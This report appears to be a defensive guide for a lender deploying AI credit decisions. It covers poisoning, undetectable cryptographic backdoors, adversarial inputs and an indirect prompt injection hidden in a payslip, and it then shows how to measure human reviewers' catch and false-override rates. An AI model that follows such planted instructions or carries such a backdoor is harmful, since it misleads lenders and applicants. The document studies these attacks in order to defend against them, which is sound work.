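*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks on AI systems by the type of system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. The system may be predictive, such as a credit-scoring model, or generative, such as a language model. The attacker may want to make the system give wrong answers, stop it working, or extract private information from it. With a generative system, the attacker may also want to use it in a way that its owner forbids.

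The catalogue is voluntary guidance and doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so buyers learn very little from a vendor's claim to "comply" with it. It is more useful to ask the vendor to list the attacks in the catalogue that apply to the product and report what happened when somebody tried each one.

### From the training data to the stored decision

Poisoning means corrupting the examples a model learns from. It can make the model worse in general, change its decisions about one target, or plant a backdoor, which is a hidden rule that changes the model's output only when an input contains a particular trigger. The lender is exposed wherever other people can add to its training data, including through data it buys, files from loan brokers, and officers' corrections that go into the next round of training.

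The main safeguard is to know where each batch of data came from and who could have changed it. In their May 2025 guidance on AI data security, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies recommend tracking the origin of data and using checksums and digital signatures to detect changes. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, so it changes if the file does. It can't reveal poisoning that happened before the lender computed it. The lender should therefore run each retrained model beside the old one on the same applications and have someone read the cases where their results differ.

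The next point of exposure is the supplied model and its software, which often includes components from companies the lender has never heard of. One of these components may contain a backdoor or ordinary malicious code. The NSA and its partners' April 2024 guidance on deploying AI systems securely tells organisations to verify the origin and integrity of what they install, test it before use, and tightly restrict access to it. A valid signature shows that a file came from the vendor, but not that the vendor is honest. If the vendor runs the model on its own computers, the lender has no file to check and depends on the contract and on indirect checks, such as rerunning old applications every week.

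Signatures also depend on cryptography, some of which now looks weaker than it did. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the affected systems and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The news site The Record reported that the NSA has told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites widely use (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The lender should ask which signature method protects its software updates and how quickly the vendor could replace it.

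Attackers can also alter the case a model is judging without changing the model. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that made self-driving cars swerve towards oncoming traffic, and stop signs that software mistook for speed limit signs. A loan applicant might similarly alter a photo of a payslip, or adjust the figures on the form until the decision changes. The lender can confirm important facts at their source, such as by asking the employer about income. It can also limit repeat applications and look for near-identical ones, because most people who probe a system have to try many small variations.

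Finally, someone who can edit the database where decisions are stored can commit fraud without fooling the model. Long-established fraud controls apply here. The person who approves a loan should not be able to alter the record of what the software recommended, and the decision log should show every change. Each day, the lender can compare the original recommendations, the officers' decisions and the payments that went out.

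### A payslip addressed to the model

Suppose the lender adds a language model to read uploaded payslips and bank statements. One applicant's payslip contains an instruction for any AI system to describe the applicant as low-risk. The instruction is invisible on screen, so the loan officer never sees it.

NIST calls this indirect prompt injection. It is "indirect" because the instruction comes from material the model is processing, not from the person operating the model. The attack can work because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the applicant's document as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. A credit-scoring model that accepts only numbers can't follow a written instruction, but it is still exposed if a language model reads the payslip and supplies those numbers.

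The lender can instruct the model to ignore any commands in documents, and this may help. But that instruction relies on the component under attack, so the lender should also limit what that component can do if the attack succeeds. The document-reading model should only fill in a fixed form with the employer's name, the monthly pay and the date. Ordinary software should reject anything else, and the part of the system that makes the recommendation should receive only the form. The document-reading model also does not need access to other applicants' records, or the ability to send messages or approve anything.

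A deceived reader could still enter $9,000 where the payslip shows $2,000, and the form would accept it because $9,000 is a plausible salary. The lender should therefore confirm the figure with the employer or the bank, at least for larger loans.

Software can also compare the text stored in a file with the text visible on the page. If the two differ greatly, a person should review the application. The system should not refuse it automatically, because payroll software sometimes leaves harmless hidden text in a document, and an honest applicant may not know it is there.

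This defence is fairly easy to test. The lender takes 200 old applications, makes a copy of each with an inserted instruction, and runs both versions. If recommendations change more often between the two versions than when the same file is run twice, the instruction is having an effect. The lender doesn't need to know which recommendations were correct. If none of the 200 changes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.5% on the success rate of these instructions. That limit doesn't apply to instructions the lender hasn't tried, and a determined applicant will look for those.

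The loan officer can also be deceived. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list spotting malicious manipulation as one of the tasks of human oversight, and warn that people can fail to detect wrong outputs.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

The supplied model is the hardest of these stages to check. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on data it has held back and finds the accuracy it was promised. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it guarantee approval for any application by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. It could quietly sell this service to borrowers.

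The paper defines the problem precisely. An honest training procedure produces a classifier h, which answers +1 or −1. A dishonest trainer has two algorithms. One produces a classifier h̃ together with a secret key. The other uses the key to turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from h appreciably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem (polynomial time). In the black-box version of this definition, the tester can only submit inputs and look at the answers. In the white-box version, the tester can also read the whole model, including all its weights, which are the numbers learned in training.

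Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that is undetectable to black-box testers, who can only submit inputs and see outputs. The proof holds for any training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers can build digital signatures from any such function. The backdoored model checks each input for a valid signature. If it finds one, the backdoor determines the output, and otherwise the original model does. To find an input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature, which the assumption rules out. The backdoored model therefore does as well as the original on any accuracy test. Someone who could read the model might notice the signature check, because this construction does nothing to hide it.

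The white-box proofs are more surprising but apply to far fewer models. One covers random Fourier features, a method that gives a network's single hidden layer random weights and trains only the output. The dishonest trainer follows the method exactly, using the data the client specified, and tampers only with the random numbers. The client can inspect the data, the weights and the random numbers and still not detect the tampering. Detecting it would require solving certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve. A similar proof covers a simple network of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron. It relies on the difficulty of the "planted clique" problem, which is to find a small group of points, all connected to one another, hidden in a large random network of points.

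The trainer activates these white-box backdoors by adding the same key to every input, so anyone who works out the change to one application can make it to any other. The signature version doesn't have this weakness. Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether a white-box backdoor would survive if engineers went on training all of the network's layers after the random start, as they usually do.

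The black-box result is the one that matters for a lender that can only test the model, because it doesn't depend on the type of model. Testing more cases wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the trigger were a particular sequence of just 40 bits, the space that five typed characters occupy and much shorter than a real signature, and that those bits were random in ordinary applications. At 10,000 applications a month, the lender would wait about nine million years, on average, to come across the trigger by chance.

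The theorem shows that a clean test result is no evidence against such a backdoor if the supplier is competent and dishonest, because the result would be the same with or without the backdoor. The lender has to base its confidence on something else, such as what the vendor stands to lose and who else had access to the model. The theorem doesn't show that any vendor has planted such a backdoor, or that many would want to.

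### Do the assumptions survive 2026?

AI systems overturned some long-standing beliefs about computational difficulty in 2026, so it is worth checking each assumption again.

Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how a new OpenAI algorithm refuted the hypothesis that every method of solving 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, needs exponential time. For a problem with n variables, the algorithm takes time that grows roughly as 2 to the power of n log log n / √(log n), up to a constant in the exponent. This is less than exponential but still much more than polynomial. One-way functions have to resist only polynomial-time algorithms, so this result does not rule them out.

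The unnamed weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported don't protect the buyer either. If one signature method failed, a dishonest trainer could use another, since the theorem holds as long as some one-way function exists. If no one-way functions existed, this kind of backdoor would be impossible, but so would most of the cryptography that protects the lender's payments and records.

The lattice assumption also appears to hold. Anthropic found a new quantum attack on certain "structured" lattices, whose regularity makes encryption more efficient. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers, reports that the company found no better quantum or conventional attack on systems that use unstructured lattices. The 2022 proof assumes that problems on arbitrary lattices are hard, so an attack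 that exploits special structure does not undermine it.

*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of work have produced no polynomial-time algorithm for the planted clique problem when the hidden group is much smaller than the square root of the number of points in the network.

Defenders have better prospects against an attacker who can corrupt the training data but does not control the training. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a backdoor planted only through the labels of training examples can't have the same protection. If a model can learn the trigger rule from poisoned examples, a defender can learn it too by repeating the attacker's training. The defender needs the model's weights and an equal number of examples, labelled by whether they set off the backdoor. If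 the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the rule was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. In practice, a defender may have no examples of the trigger to work from until after an attack, so the lender should keep the original files from any suspicious application. The proof doesn't cover a vendor who sets the weights directly or chooses the random numbers, so a dishonest supplier remains the harder problem.

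### Countermeasures that don't require detection

Since testing may never find a backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues look for ways to make one harmless. One way is to have the trainer prove mathematically that it ran the agreed procedure. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, or the client must supply them, because tampering with them can be enough to plant a backdoor. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The method also suits only a client that knows exactly what training it wants and is renting computers to do it. Most lenders lack that expertise, so they buy a finished product.

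The client could instead train the delivered model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but this may fail completely. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives identical answers and that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot change.

A third approach is to make several copies of each application, add small random changes to each copy, run the model on all of them, and average the answers. This disables a backdoor that needs a precise adjustment much smaller than the random changes. But a trainer who knows how large the lender's random changes are can design a backdoor that needs a bigger adjustment, and making the random changes larger reduces the model's accuracy on honest applications.

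The lender has some cheaper options of its own. It could round the requested amount to the nearest $100 before the model sees it, which removes one of the places where someone could hide a trigger. It could also buy a second, simpler model from an unrelated supplier and send applications to an officer when the two models disagree widely. If the models don't share components, a trigger for one should have no special effect on the other. Capping the amount that software can recommend without further checks would limit the loss even if these measures fail.

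### What certificates and security tests show

Vendors usually answer questions about security with documents, which support different claims. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, means that an auditor found a working management process, in which the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and arranged to review them. This matters because a vendor with nobody in charge of security is unlikely to fix problems quickly. But the auditor may not have tested the model by attacking it, so a certified vendor could still sell one that follows instructions in a payslip.

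In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break into a defined set of systems within a limited time. A good report shows what problems they found and whether the vendor fixed them. The lender should read the scope first, because the test may have covered the website and the network but not the model.

A vendor may also report that its model resisted a fixed set of known attacks. This shows that those attacks no longer work, but real attackers change their approach when one fails. In an adaptive test, the testers know how the defence works and design their attacks around it.

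In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published adaptive tests of twelve defences for language models, including defences against hidden instructions. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The testers were experts with plenty of computing power. A typical loan applicant would do much worse, unless they could buy an attack from someone else.

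The lender should therefore ask whether the testers knew how the defence worked, how many attempts they made, whether they changed their methods after failing, and which version they tested. A success rate reported without the number of attempts is hard to use, since a 1% success rate is a much greater risk when an attacker has a thousand tries than when they have one.

There is very little evidence that following a security standard leads to fewer attacks on AI systems. Showing this would require comparing the number of incidents at similar organisations with and without a certificate. Those counts would be incomplete, because many victims never discover an attack and others don't report it. The comparison could also mislead, because an organisation with good monitoring will find and report more incidents than a careless one. Companies that choose to get certified may also have been more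 careful from the start. The lender can reasonably require a vendor to have a certificate, but it has no sound basis for lowering its estimate of the risk by any particular amount because of one.

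## Measuring whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

After this testing, the lender still has a system that makes about 500 wrong recommendations a month. The lender relies on its loan officers to correct them, and it probably tells applicants and regulators that a person reviews every decision. It can find out whether this review works by counting how many wrong recommendations the officers correct and how many correct ones they wrongly overturn.

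### Automation bias

Automation bias, or undue deference to software, can cause two kinds of mistake. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls them commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the software gave no prompt. A loan officer makes a commission error by confirming the software's refusal when the payslip in the file shows enough income. The officer makes an omission error by not checking a forged bank statement because the software missed it.

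Reviewers can easily overlook omission errors because they never have to agree with anything false. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes a study in which ten UK breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal because the study was small and its designers had deliberately included many AI errors.

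That study compared people's decisions with and without an automated recommendation, which is necessary to show automation bias. An officer who confirms a wrong refusal may have deferred to the software, but might also have refused the same applicant without it. The lender first needs to know how many errors its officers miss. It can investigate the cause later, because the applicant loses the loan either way.

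### Catch rate and false override rate

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct. The false override rate is the share of correct outputs that reviewers change to wrong ones. The lender can get a first estimate of both by looking up what the officers did with the 300 files that its senior underwriters judged. The software was wrong on 15 of those files and right on 285.

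Suppose the officers corrected 4 of the 15 wrong recommendations and wrongly overrode 9 of the 285 right ones. The catch rate is then 27%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 11% to 52%, and the false override rate is 3.2%, with an interval from 1.7% to 5.9%. The catch rate is too imprecise to be of much use because a random sample contains so few errors.

A third figure, the override rate, is the share of all outputs that reviewers change. It can't show whether review helps, because it is calculated straight from the decision log without working out which decisions were right. That also makes it easy to produce and therefore tempting to report. Suppose officers change 410 of a month's 10,000 recommendations, an override rate of 4.1%. At that same rate, they could have cut the month's errors from 500 to 90 if all 410 recommendations were wrong, or raised them to 910 if all 410 were right.

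A very low override rate is just as ambiguous. It could mean that the software is nearly always right or that nobody is reading the files. A target for overrides would make the rate even harder to interpret, because busy officers could meet it most easily by changing some recommendations at random.

### A seeded-error test

A seeded error is a known wrong output that a tester places among real cases. Seeding lets the lender measure the catch rate without waiting for enough natural errors. The underwriters choose 60 old applications they agree on, change the names and dates, and attach a wrong recommendation to each. The lender adds these files to the officers' ordinary queue over a month. Because the applications are old, no real applicant is waiting for the result.

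If the officers correct 54 of the 60, the catch rate is 90%, and the Wilson interval runs from about 80% to 95%. The lender can therefore be fairly confident that its officers catch at least three-quarters of errors like these.

It is better to base seeded errors on mistakes that underwriters have found in real samples, such as a misread payslip or a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. It is easy to write errors that are too obvious, such as refusing an applicant with a large salary and no debts, which will surprise any officer who glances at the file. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used realistic errors to test an AI model that checked drafts containing financial figures. Each draft had either no error or one wrong figure, such as a number from an old reporting period or another company, or one with two digits swapped.

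The catch rate in that experiment also depended heavily on the effort spent checking. The model could look up individual lines in a company's accounts, and it caught a third of the seeded errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. The lender should therefore run its test at the officers' normal pace. A test on a quiet training day, with six minutes for each file, reveals little about how many errors officers catch when they spend twenty seconds.

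The share of wrong recommendations can also affect how often officers catch them. Adding 60 seeded files to 10,000 real ones raises that share from 5% to about 5.6%, which officers are unlikely to notice. If a third of the files in a special session were wrong, officers would soon become suspicious and would probably catch more errors than usual.

The test can't rank individual officers unless each gets many seeded files. If ten officers get six each, the interval for the catch rate of one who catches all six runs from 61% to 100%. Seeding also measures only the catch rate, so an officer who rejected every recommendation would score 60 out of 60. The lender also needs a sample of correct recommendations to find out how many the officers wrongly reject.

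### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose the officers had caught only 15 of the 60 seeded errors, or 25%, and had a false override rate of 3%. Of the month's 500 wrong recommendations, they would correct 125 and leave 375. They would also change 3% of the 9,500 correct recommendations, which would create 285 new errors. The lender would end up with 660 errors, 160 more than if the software had decided alone.

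A 3% false override rate sounds small, but there are nineteen correct recommendations for every wrong one. If e is the system's error rate, c the catch rate and f the false override rate, the error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + f(1 − e).

The first term covers the errors that reviewers miss and the second covers those they introduce. Review reduces the number of errors only if this sum is smaller than e, which simplifies to

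c × e > f × (1 − e).

Review reduces the total number of errors only if the catch rate times the error rate exceeds the false override rate times the share of correct outputs. For the lender, the catch rate must exceed 0.03 × 0.95 / 0.05, or 57%. Officers who caught 90% of errors would be well above that threshold. They would miss 50 errors and introduce 285 new ones, for a total of 335.

Now suppose the vendor improves the software until its error rate is 1%, or 100 errors a month. Officers with the same false override rate would wrongly override 297 of the 9,900 correct recommendations. Even if they caught all 100 errors, the lender would have nearly three times as many errors as before review. For review to reduce errors, the officers would have to wrongly override fewer than about 1% of correct recommendations.

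Reviewers reduce the total number of errors only if the system's error rate is above f / (c + f), where c is the share of wrong decisions they catch and f is the share of correct decisions they spoil. For officers who catch 25% and spoil 3%, this threshold is 10.7%. The same officers could do harm if the system's error rate fell below that, so the lender should repeat the calculation whenever the software improves.

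Small uncertainties in the false override rate make a large difference to the catch rate needed to break even. The interval from the 285 correct files ran from 1.7% to 5.9%, so the required catch rate could be anywhere from 32% to more than 100%. If officers had wrongly overridden 34 of 1,140 correct files, the interval would be 2.1% to 4.1% and the required catch rate between about 41% and 79%. An organisation that has measured only its catch rate therefore can't tell whether its reviewers correct more decisions than they spoil.

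All of this assumes that every error costs the same. If corrected errors cost more on average than new ones, a lower catch rate is enough, because each side of the condition has to be multiplied by the average cost of its errors. Suppose the officers only ever change approvals to refusals. At the earlier micro-loan costs of about $155 for a wrong approval and $65 for a wrong refusal, the 125 corrections save $19,375 and the 285 new errors cost $18,525. The lender gains $850 before paying the officers, so its managers could sincerely conclude that review works, even though it led the lender to wrongly refuse 285 people.

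The calculation should also include the officers' time. If they spend 1,000 hours a month on review, at six minutes per file, that is eight hours for each of the 125 errors they catch. *Counting the Bandages* gave its AI reviewer a similar calculation, treating each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours. With those values, checking every line was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

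### What happens when the advice is wrong

Researchers have run versions of the seeded-error test on several professions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and grade each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

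Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested grade was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, so even the most experienced group graded most mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that the readings had no consequences for patients, and that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than a system in clinical use would make. Dratsch and colleagues also gave a suggestion with every mammogram, so the results don't show how the radiologists would have done without one. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead experts, but we can't use it to estimate reliably how often that happens in a hospital.

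Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in blood vessels) in brain scans. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. A study of nine readers doesn't overturn the mammography result, but it is a reason not to assume that every expert defers to the AI.

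Neither study shows whether people defer to AI in particular or to advice in general. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the mark was harsh, while others saw work that deserved 2, so it was lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a human colleague or an AI system, and then asked the teacher to give their own.

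If every teacher had left the harsh 5 unchanged, the final marks would have been 3 points away from the fair one. The average distance was 1.39 points when the mark supposedly came from a colleague and 1.59 when it supposedly came from AI. After adjusting for differences such as the teachers' subjects and counties, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22% of the average distance under the human label. They found no significant difference between the labels for lenient marks. That result alone is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but a combined analysis found that the label mattered more when the mark was harsh.

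The gap under the human label is arguably more worrying than the headline result of 22%. Teachers who had the correct answers and thought they were checking a colleague's mark still ended up well short of the fair mark on average, so most of the failure came from having any suggested mark at all. Sánchez describes a similar result for physicians, whose accuracy suffered about equally from the same wrong advice whether it was attributed to AI or to a human expert.

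Teachers who thought more highly of the AI's ability tended to correct the harsh mark less. The researchers asked for these opinions only after the teachers had given their marks, so a high opinion of the AI may have been a justification for the marks rather than a cause of them. The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. An organisation that picks its most technically confident staff as reviewers shouldn't assume they will be the most sceptical.

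For the lender, a wrong refusal is equivalent to a harsh mark. The lender should seed equal numbers of wrong refusals and wrong approvals and report the catch rate for each, because a good overall rate could hide a poor one for the errors that hurt applicants most. With 30 errors of each type, catching 27 of one type would still give an interval from 74% to 97%, so separate results require a larger test.

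Sending the cases an AI is unsure about to a person brings little benefit if the person sees the AI's wrong answer first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76 of them. Showing people the model's two most likely answers made them much more accurate on the questions it had got right, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on the ones it had got wrong. On those, people who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

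### Bias that no single file reveals

Discrimination is harder to catch than a wrong mark because each decision can look reasonable by itself. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied discrimination for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). They recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany.

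The applicants in the experiment were 528 members of the public, who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a separate account by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how the professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from twelve pairs of these applicants. The professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. A third of the professionals worked without AI recommendations. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI, which didn't use gender or nationality, and the rest saw those of a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and Germans.

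The professionals followed the two systems equally often. The generic AI moved their choices against women and Italians, even though the researchers had warned its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because the professionals still had their own preferences. In later interviews, participants said they would generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair.

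The EU Policy Lab (2024), which conducted the research, reported in an earlier summary that the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice. The two accounts are compatible, because people can follow two systems equally often without following either very often. For oversight, the important finding is that the professionals resisted the discriminatory system no more than the fair one.

A seeded-error test would not have measured this failure, because choosing the German man in one pair may be defensible and the pattern appears only across hundreds of choices. There may also be no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a vendor and the organisation using its product may interpret fairness in hiring differently, which makes it hard to tell whether automation bias has distorted a decision. The lender can at least compare refusal and error rates by group before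 and after the officers' review, to see whether the officers narrow or widen the differences.

### Experts who ignore good advice

Much of the evidence shows under-reliance, where people ignore good advice from AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found this to be more common than over-reliance. Clinicians show both. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study made up mostly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the AI's incorrect recommendations. It contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied very little on AI advice and heavily on their own judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes clinicians who dismissed alerts, and others whose trust collapsed after they saw an error, even though the system was performing as expected.

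*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of under-reliance. In it, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients, with or without an AI system's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The average judgement of five chest specialists served as the correct answer. Unlike the mammography experiment, this one used a real system's actual predictions, and the system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

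Most of the radiologists would have done better by copying the AI, yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. Their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, so they weren't ignoring it. Confident predictions improved their assessments, while uncertain ones made them worse. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did make the radiologists more accurate, so they had useful information to add.

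To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who combines evidence according to the rules of probability. Leaving out a constant and random error, their model is

log(odds with AI) = b × (AI's evidence) + d × log(odds without AI).

The odds are the probability that the patient has a condition divided by the probability that they don't. The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its output is if the condition is present than if it is absent. For an ideal reasoner, b and d both equal 1. In the best-fitting model, d was 0.87 and b was only 0.26. So an AI output that should have multiplied the odds by nine multiplied them by about 1.8 (9 to the power of 0.26). The paper calls this "automation neglect", the opposite of automation bias.

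Besides giving the AI's opinion too little weight, the radiologists treated it as independent of their own, though both came largely from the same X-ray. This second mistake helps explain why the AI sometimes did harm, because someone who only gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction. Similarly, if a loan officer and the software both rely on the same misleading payslip, their agreement isn't two pieces of evidence. Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by AI.

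This result complicates plans to make reviewers more sceptical. Scepticism may raise the catch rate, but it can also raise the false override rate. When the system is usually right, the extra false overrides can easily outnumber the extra errors caught.

### When a person and an AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences by Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

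Both comparisons are correct. The comparison with officers alone is relevant if the lender would otherwise have them decide without the software. The Swedish breast-screening trial made this kind of comparison, and AI helped the radiologists find more cancers. To find out whether officers improve on the software, which is also what the break-even condition measures, the lender needs the comparison with the software alone.

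The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. People identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

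In the bird task, the AI misidentified 27 of every 100 photographs, while people working with the AI misidentified only 10. People must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, a catch rate of at least 63%, while changing few of its correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Someone barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

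This explanation is plausible, but it implies a problem for many organisations, which buy a system because it performs better than their staff and then ask the same staff to correct it.

Newer evidence mostly supports the general result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when it considered only the studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that the problem was fading. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

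AI agents searched for studies and extracted the data for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. The results also varied enormously between experiments, so we can't use the average to predict what will happen in any one office. The loss can be large, as in a trial Sánchez describes in which fifty physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 74% for physicians without access to GPT-4, now an old model, and 76% for those with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

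### Applying laboratory rates to real work

Some of these experiments reported enough detail to calculate how often the AI must be wrong before their reviewers would improve on it. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when an AI tool was right and 40% when it was wrong. The clinicians' confidence did not follow the tool's accuracy, so asking them how sure they felt would not have revealed when the tool was wrong.

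In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. In one version of the task, they saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted their own. When the AI was wrong, they disagreed with it 74% of the time and kept their answer in 84% of those cases, so they caught 62% of its errors. When the AI was right, they disagreed with it 11% of the time and kept their answer in 41% of those cases, so they wrongly overrode about 4% of its correct answers.

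| Reviewers | Right when the AI was wrong | Wrong when the AI was right | AI error rate above which review helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 20% | 51% |
| The same study, moderately experienced | 25% | 19% | 43% |
| The same study, very experienced | 46% | 18% | 28% |
| *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians | 40% | 38% | 48% |
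| *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, advice only after disagreement | 62% | 4% | 6.5% |

Few organisations would buy a system that was wrong 28% of the time, let alone 51%. If these rates applied in practice, most of these reviewers would make a reasonably good system worse. Even the people matching faces, who did far better than the others, would slightly raise the error rate of a system that was wrong 5% of the time.

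But these rates probably don't carry over directly to everyday use. The radiologists had to choose the exact grade on a scale, which makes their error rate look worse than it would for a yes-or-no decision. Researchers also tend to choose difficult cases and include many AI errors, because they would otherwise need thousands of readings. When errors are rare, reviewers may become less alert and catch fewer of them. They may also override the system less often, which would lower the false override rate. These two changes have opposite effects on the total number of mistakes, and laboratory studies can't show which effect is larger in a particular office.

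Reviewers also change over time. Sánchez describes a study of 19 endoscopists in Poland who began using AI to find adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. Other changes over those months could explain the drop, but if people do lose skill when they rely on software, reviewers may also catch fewer of a system's errors over time. A seeded-error test from the system's first month would then overstate how many they catch a year later.

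The published studies therefore give good reason to doubt that an unmeasured review step works, but their numbers are poor inputs for the break-even condition, so the lender needs its own.

### Acceptance without accuracy

A human reviewer can make a system more acceptable without making it more accurate. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review by researchers who study oversight, finds strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI decisions when a human is involved, but only limited evidence that the human reduces the risks. People may assume that the reviewer can explain the decision, consider their circumstances or change the outcome, but a reviewer can change the outcome only with the authority to do so.

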